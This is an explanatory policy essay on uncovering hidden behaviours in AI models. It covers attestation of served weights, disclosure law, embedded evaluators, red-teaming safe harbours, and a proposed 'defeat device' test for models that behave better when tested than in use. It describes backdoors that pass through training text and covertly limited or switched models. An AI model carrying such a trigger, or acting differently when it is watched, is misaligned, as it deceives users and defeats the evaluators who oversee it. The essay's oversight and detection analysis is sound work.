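A large training run combines results from thousands of chips, and the order in which it combines them can change with slight variations in timing or when a chip fails. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so tiny differences can grow. Developers can enforce a fixed order, which somewhat slows training, and they can repeat small runs exactly on the same hardware and software. To repeat the training of a leading model, an auditor would also need the vendor's data, a matching data centre and probably months of computing time.

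Wheeler's method doesn't transfer easily to model training either. It works for compilers because correct ones preserve what a program does, even if they translate it differently. But chips that round differently can train different models from the same data, so a mismatch would not be evidence of cheating.

Even if an auditor repeated the training and got an identical model, that model could still contain a trigger. In the Fanta experiment, a preference for the soft drink passed from one model to another through training text on unrelated subjects. An auditor who repeated that training would get the same biased model but find no mention of Fanta in the text. Similarly, Thompson's compiler passed on a backdoor that was no longer in its source code.

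### What attestation would show about a switched model

Attestation would have been more useful when OpenAI rerouted Codex requests in February 2026. If OpenAI had logged the hashes of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2 and run both on attested servers, the user's program could have rejected any server that attested to weights other than GPT-5.3-Codex's. The user would not have had to trust the model name in a log file or run a statistical test on the answers.

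The attestation has to cover the machine that computes the answer. Many services first send a request to a program that chooses a model, and an attestation of that program alone would not identify the chosen model. In PCC, servers can check each other's attestations on behalf of the user's device. A customer would then also have to examine the routing program to make sure it rejects or reports substitute models.

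The methods that Anthropic listed for limiting Fable 5 would be harder to interpret. A steering vector or a fine-tuning add-on is extra data, so if the attestation covered everything the server loaded, an outsider could see from the hashes that the server had loaded something besides the main weights. If the vendor kept the contents private, as Meta does with its models and prompts, the outsider could not tell whether the addition fixed a bug or gave competitors worse answers.

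Even in the simpler Codex case, the hashes would have shown only that GPT-5.2 had replaced GPT-5.3-Codex. The user would still have had to give both models the same work and compare the results to find out how much worse GPT-5.2's answers were.

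## What regulators can require and inspect

Apple chose to open its servers' software to outside researchers, but most AI companies have not done the same. The law could require them to disclose hidden behaviours, admit inspectors, or let outsiders test their products. Apple itself has faced the duty to disclose, over a behaviour it put into older iPhones.

### Misleading by omission

An old phone battery can't always supply the current the processor needs at its busiest, and the phone may then switch itself off. In 2017, Apple's iOS 10.2.1 and 11.2 updates prevented this by slowing the processor when the battery was worn. Apple did not tell owners that the updates could slow their phones. In December 2017, John Poole, who founded the company behind the Geekbench speed test, published the scores of thousands of iPhones. Scores for the same model should have clustered around one value, but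 after the updates many clustered around several lower values. Within days, Apple confirmed that it was slowing phones with worn batteries.

A French inquiry into Apple's slowing of old iPhones opened in January 2018 after a complaint from the association Halt Planned Obsolescence, according to DW's *Apple fined €25 million for slowing iPhone software* (2020). The consumer protection agency, the DGCCRF, concluded that Apple's silence was "a misleading commercial practice by omission", as JURIST's *France fines Apple €25 million for slowing old iPhones without warning* (2020) reports. The agency objected to the missing warning rather than the slowing, which had a reasonable purpose. Owners could not go back to the earlier software, so some bought a new battery or a new phone. 9to5Mac reports that the agency sent its findings to the Paris prosecutor in 2019. With the prosecutor's agreement,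 Apple then settled by agreeing to pay €25 million and post a notice on its website for a month, so no court tested the finding.

The French rule implements the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Under the directive, a trader misleads by omission if it leaves out information that an average consumer needs for an informed decision, and the omission is likely to change that decision. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the trader meant to deceive. Information the trader supplies too late or in an obscure form can also count as omitted, so one paragraph in a 319-page system card might not be enough.

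A newer directive, 2024/825, bans two of these practices in all circumstances from 27 September 2026. A trader may not withhold from consumers the fact that a software update will make a product or digital service work worse. It also may not hide that a product works less well with another maker's supplies, as HP did with ink cartridges.

These rules only partly cover the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5. They protect consumers, but Anthropic expected the limits to affect mainly a small number of organisations. The limits were also present at launch, so the new ban on silent harmful updates would probably not have applied even if it had been in force. A private subscriber could still have argued that Anthropic omitted important information, but would have had trouble showing that a limit on 0.03% of traffic affected the decision to subscribe. A business customer would have had to rely on its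 contract and the general law of misrepresentation.

### What vendors must reveal about AI products

No major EU or American rule requires a vendor to list the conditions under which its product behaves differently, though several require something close to it.

| Rule | What the vendor must reveal | Would it cover an unannounced weakening of answers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation to regulators; a model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it | Arguably, but the Act does not mention such behaviour |
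| EU Data Act | What data a connected product generates and how the user can get it | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Security properties, the length of support, and exploited vulnerabilities | No, unless the weakening also created a security flaw |
| US federal procurement rules | Model or system cards, usage policies and, on request, more about training | Only if it was ideological, or if the card mentioned it |

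The AI Act comes closest to requiring vendors to disclose hidden behaviours. Since August 2025, the maker of a general-purpose model has had to give companies that build AI systems on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. A company that built a product on Fable 5 could reasonably have argued that a deliberate limit is a limitation it should have been told about. But the Act's list of the minimum information required includes items such as the model's intended tasks, architecture and input formats, and does not mention triggers. Ordinary users have no right to this information.

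The Act's voluntary code of practice, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, goes further for the most powerful models. Signatories report to the Commission's AI Office how they intend a model to behave, which topics it should refuse and what its system prompt contains. A vendor that secretly weakened some answers and left this out of its report would mislead the AI Office. But the report is not public, and a vendor could claim that a weakened answer is not a refusal.

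The Data Act gives users of connected machines a right to the data those machines produce, so it would have been more useful to the owners of the Polish trains or the Oslo buses than to a chatbot customer. Fault records can help an owner notice a lock, but the maker doesn't have to explain what caused the fault. The Cyber Resilience Act is about protecting products from attackers, and most of its duties start only in December 2027. A model that secretly gives competitors poor advice could still be secure in the Act's sense.

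American procurement rules ban one kind of hidden behaviour. An executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers have not deliberately encoded partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies, in memorandum M-26-04, to obtain documents such as system cards from vendors and to give users a way to report bad answers. If an agency bought DeepSeek R1, the model's stock statements about Taiwan would clearly violate the rule. The rule would not cover poor advice on training a rival's model, because such advice is not ideological.

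### The Commission's powers

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand a company's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if it suspects an EU-wide risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must give access through its API or by other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can order the company to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on sale before August 2025.

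For hidden behaviours, the power to demand information is more useful than API access because it covers the company's records. Regulators can also punish false answers. For example, the Commission could ask whether a service ever lowers the quality of its answers without telling the user, and could fine the company for a false reply alone. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

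But the Commission can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act. It needs grounds such as a suspected breach of a documentation duty or a serious risk to public safety. A vendor whose AI product quietly favoured the vendor's own cloud service in its answers might break consumer or competition law without breaking the Act, and other authorities would have to investigate using other powers.

The United States has no equivalent. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced models. None of the proposals is law. One, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

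### Evaluators whom the companies invite

Two American companies have meanwhile let private evaluators in voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, was receiving "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' reports but can require the evaluators to remove certain sensitive findings.

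The first results show how much that exception can matter. In early November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what it showed.

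OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell well short of this. Outsiders cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that there are no standards yet for this kind of work.

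The terms differ between organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. According to Apollo's summary, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined.

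Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to check OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff. The team will see raw reasoning text, which customers don't get, and will report which of its requests for further access OpenAI refused. It is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

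These evaluators can see much of the evidence that was missing from the dispute over Claude and users' code. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz also quotes, they can examine source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the responsible engineers. An evaluator with that access could often tell whether a behaviour was planted or accidental.

None of these evaluators has been asked to look for behaviours that a vendor has hidden. Apollo is investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. But a limit that the developer designed, such as Anthropic's in June, works as the developer intends. An evaluator who came across such a limit might also find that the company considered it confidential. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety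 assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw, but it could let a vendor remove the evidence of a hidden behaviour before customers learn of it.

### Testing without an invitation

An investigator who has no agreement with the vendor faces two legal obstacles, copyright law and the vendor's terms of service. Under EU law, a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors, though Newag disputes how far that right extends. In the United States, section 1201 of the Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a technical lock on copyrighted material, including software, even on a machine the investigator owns.

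Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions from copyright law's ban on bypassing digital locks. One of them allows good-faith research into security flaws on lawfully acquired devices. In July 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency opposed an exemption for vehicle software because it feared that owners would tamper with their emission controls. Two months later, it accused Volkswagen of hiding a defeat device in such software. The security research exemption would cover a search for a remote shutdown channel that an attacker could use. It is less clear whether it would cover a search for a function that only serves the vendor's interests, since that may not count as a security flaw.

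In 2024 researchers asked for a new exemption from section 1201 of copyright law to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress refused in October of that year, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The Register accepted that the research was valuable but found that section 1201 was not the main obstacle. The researchers mainly complained about suspended accounts and restrictive terms of service, which an exemption would not change. The refusal does limited harm to testers, because sending a hosted model ordinary prompts and recording its answers probably doesn't bypass any digital lock and so needs no exemption. The exemptions are due for renewal in 2027.

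Terms of service are the more practical problem. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid users to reverse engineer its models or bypass its protective measures. Breaking such terms is not usually a crime. A federal court in Washington, D.C. ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that researchers who planned to test job sites with fake accounts would not violate the main computer crime law merely by breaching the sites' terms. But the vendor can still close the account, which could end an investigation like the one into Codex, where the affected account was the best place to look for the behaviour.

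Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly (a "legal safe harbour"). Companies would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, or at least to give them an independent review or a fair appeal. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter in support.

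If researchers testing for hidden behaviours have to register before a safe harbour protects them, the vendor knows which accounts are theirs and could treat those accounts differently. Researchers could use ordinary accounts if the safe harbour instead applied after testing, to anyone who could show a good-faith test plan written beforehand. Vendors can fairly object that someone trying to extract dangerous information could write a test plan too. They might accept this arrangement more easily for tests that contain no harmful requests, such as matched programming tasks.

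### Ferrara's defeat device for AI

Ferrara proposes to borrow both the concept and the enforcement methods of vehicle law. His definition of a defeat device in an AI system has three elements:

- A discriminator is some property π of the input that is more common in tests than in use, or the reverse.
- A concealed swap is a systematic change in the model's output that depends on π, where neither the model nor its operators have declared π as a trigger.
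- A gap is a better result in tests than in use on the test's own criterion φ.

In symbols, the gap condition is

average φ in tests − average φ in use ≥ Δ, with Δ > 0.

Ferrara's clearest commercial example is from April 2025, when Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots. The experimental version briefly came second, but Meta released a different model to the public. A safety filter that openly refuses a request is not a defeat device, because its operator has declared it.

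If regulators adopted the idea, they could require companies to compare a model's behaviour in tests and in use, and verify the comparison on the deployed product. Companies would be strictly liable for devices they had engineered, so a regulator would not have to prove fault, and third parties could bring their own cases. Ferrara writes that neither the EU AI Act nor the main American risk framework includes a difference between tested and deployed behaviour among the failures it regulates. He leaves the detailed legal analysis to later work.

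The June limits on Fable 5 would probably escape this definition because Anthropic had declared the trigger in its system card. Users received no notice, but the definition does not distinguish between telling users and publishing a system card. Even if Anthropic had published nothing, the limits would have been hard to detect. If they cut the success rate by 20 percentage points on 0.03% of requests, the average gap across all requests would be 0.0003 × 20 = 0.006 points, and no regulator could set Δ that low. A benchmark that contained no such requests would show no gap. The comparison would have to concentrate on the affected subject, so somebody would first have to suspect that the model was limited there.

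Ferrara proposes strict liability only for engineered devices, although his definition ignores intent and he counts 19 of his 30 documented cases as having emerged in training without anyone installing them. A regulator would therefore have to prove that the company built the device, which requires the same internal records as before. American vehicle law avoids this problem by defining a defeat device by its effect.

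Vehicle law relies on a numerical limit on emissions and a compulsory list of control devices, and AI law mostly lacks both. No law limits how bad a chatbot's advice may be. This is a serious objection, but a regulator can still compare a model with itself on matched tasks without deciding how good its answers ought to be. The regulator would need a threshold for differences too small to matter. There is no similar substitute for the compulsory list, but legislators could require one for AI products.

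### What a declared list might contain

A useful list of conditions that affect a model's answers would include only those that the vendor has deliberately built in or has since discovered, and that give some users a materially worse or different service than they would expect. A complete list would be endless, since every word of a prompt affects the answers. The list would have to cover the whole product, including filters and system prompts. The table shows a draft entry for the June limits, with a public part and a confidential part for the regulator.

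| Item | Public entry | For the regulator only |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Requests for help with building the most advanced language models | The classifier, its threshold and sample requests |
| Change | The model gives less effective help | Which technical method applies to which requests |
| Size | About 0.03% of traffic; the average loss of quality on affected tasks | Full test results, including false alarms |
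| Notice | None when it happens | Why a notice would defeat the purpose |
| Dates | In force from 9 June 2026 | Version history and who approved the change |

Anthropic had already published most of the middle column in its system card. The main addition is the loss of quality, from which customers would have known whether to expect slightly worse answers or useless ones. Someone trying to evade the safeguard would learn little from that figure, because the exact boundary of the trigger would remain secret. A vendor can therefore keep how a safeguard works secret and still appear on a public list. The list would not replace a notice to affected users, but a vendor that gave no notice would have to justify that to somebody outside the company.

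Some safeguards work only if nobody knows they exist. The decoy tool descriptions in Claude Code, meant to mislead rivals who copied its traffic, are an example. A vendor could publish a broader entry stating that it may feed false data to accounts it suspects of copying, and register the details confidentially. Because a vendor could use a vague entry about security to hide almost anything, the entry should come with a limit on who may be affected and a way for customers to ask the regulator whether it applied to them.

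A compulsory list would help most when someone found a behaviour that was not on it. At present, an investigator who demonstrates a stable difference still has to prove that the vendor intended it. With a compulsory list, failing to declare a built-in behaviour would itself be a violation, as it is for American carmakers, and the regulator could demand records to find out whether the vendor had built it in. If the behaviour was an accident, like the insecure code that DeepSeek may never have known about, the vendor would have to add it to the list within a set time or fix it. Vendors would receive many mistaken reports, so the regulator would probably have to ask for a matched test that a second group had repeated before it opened a case.
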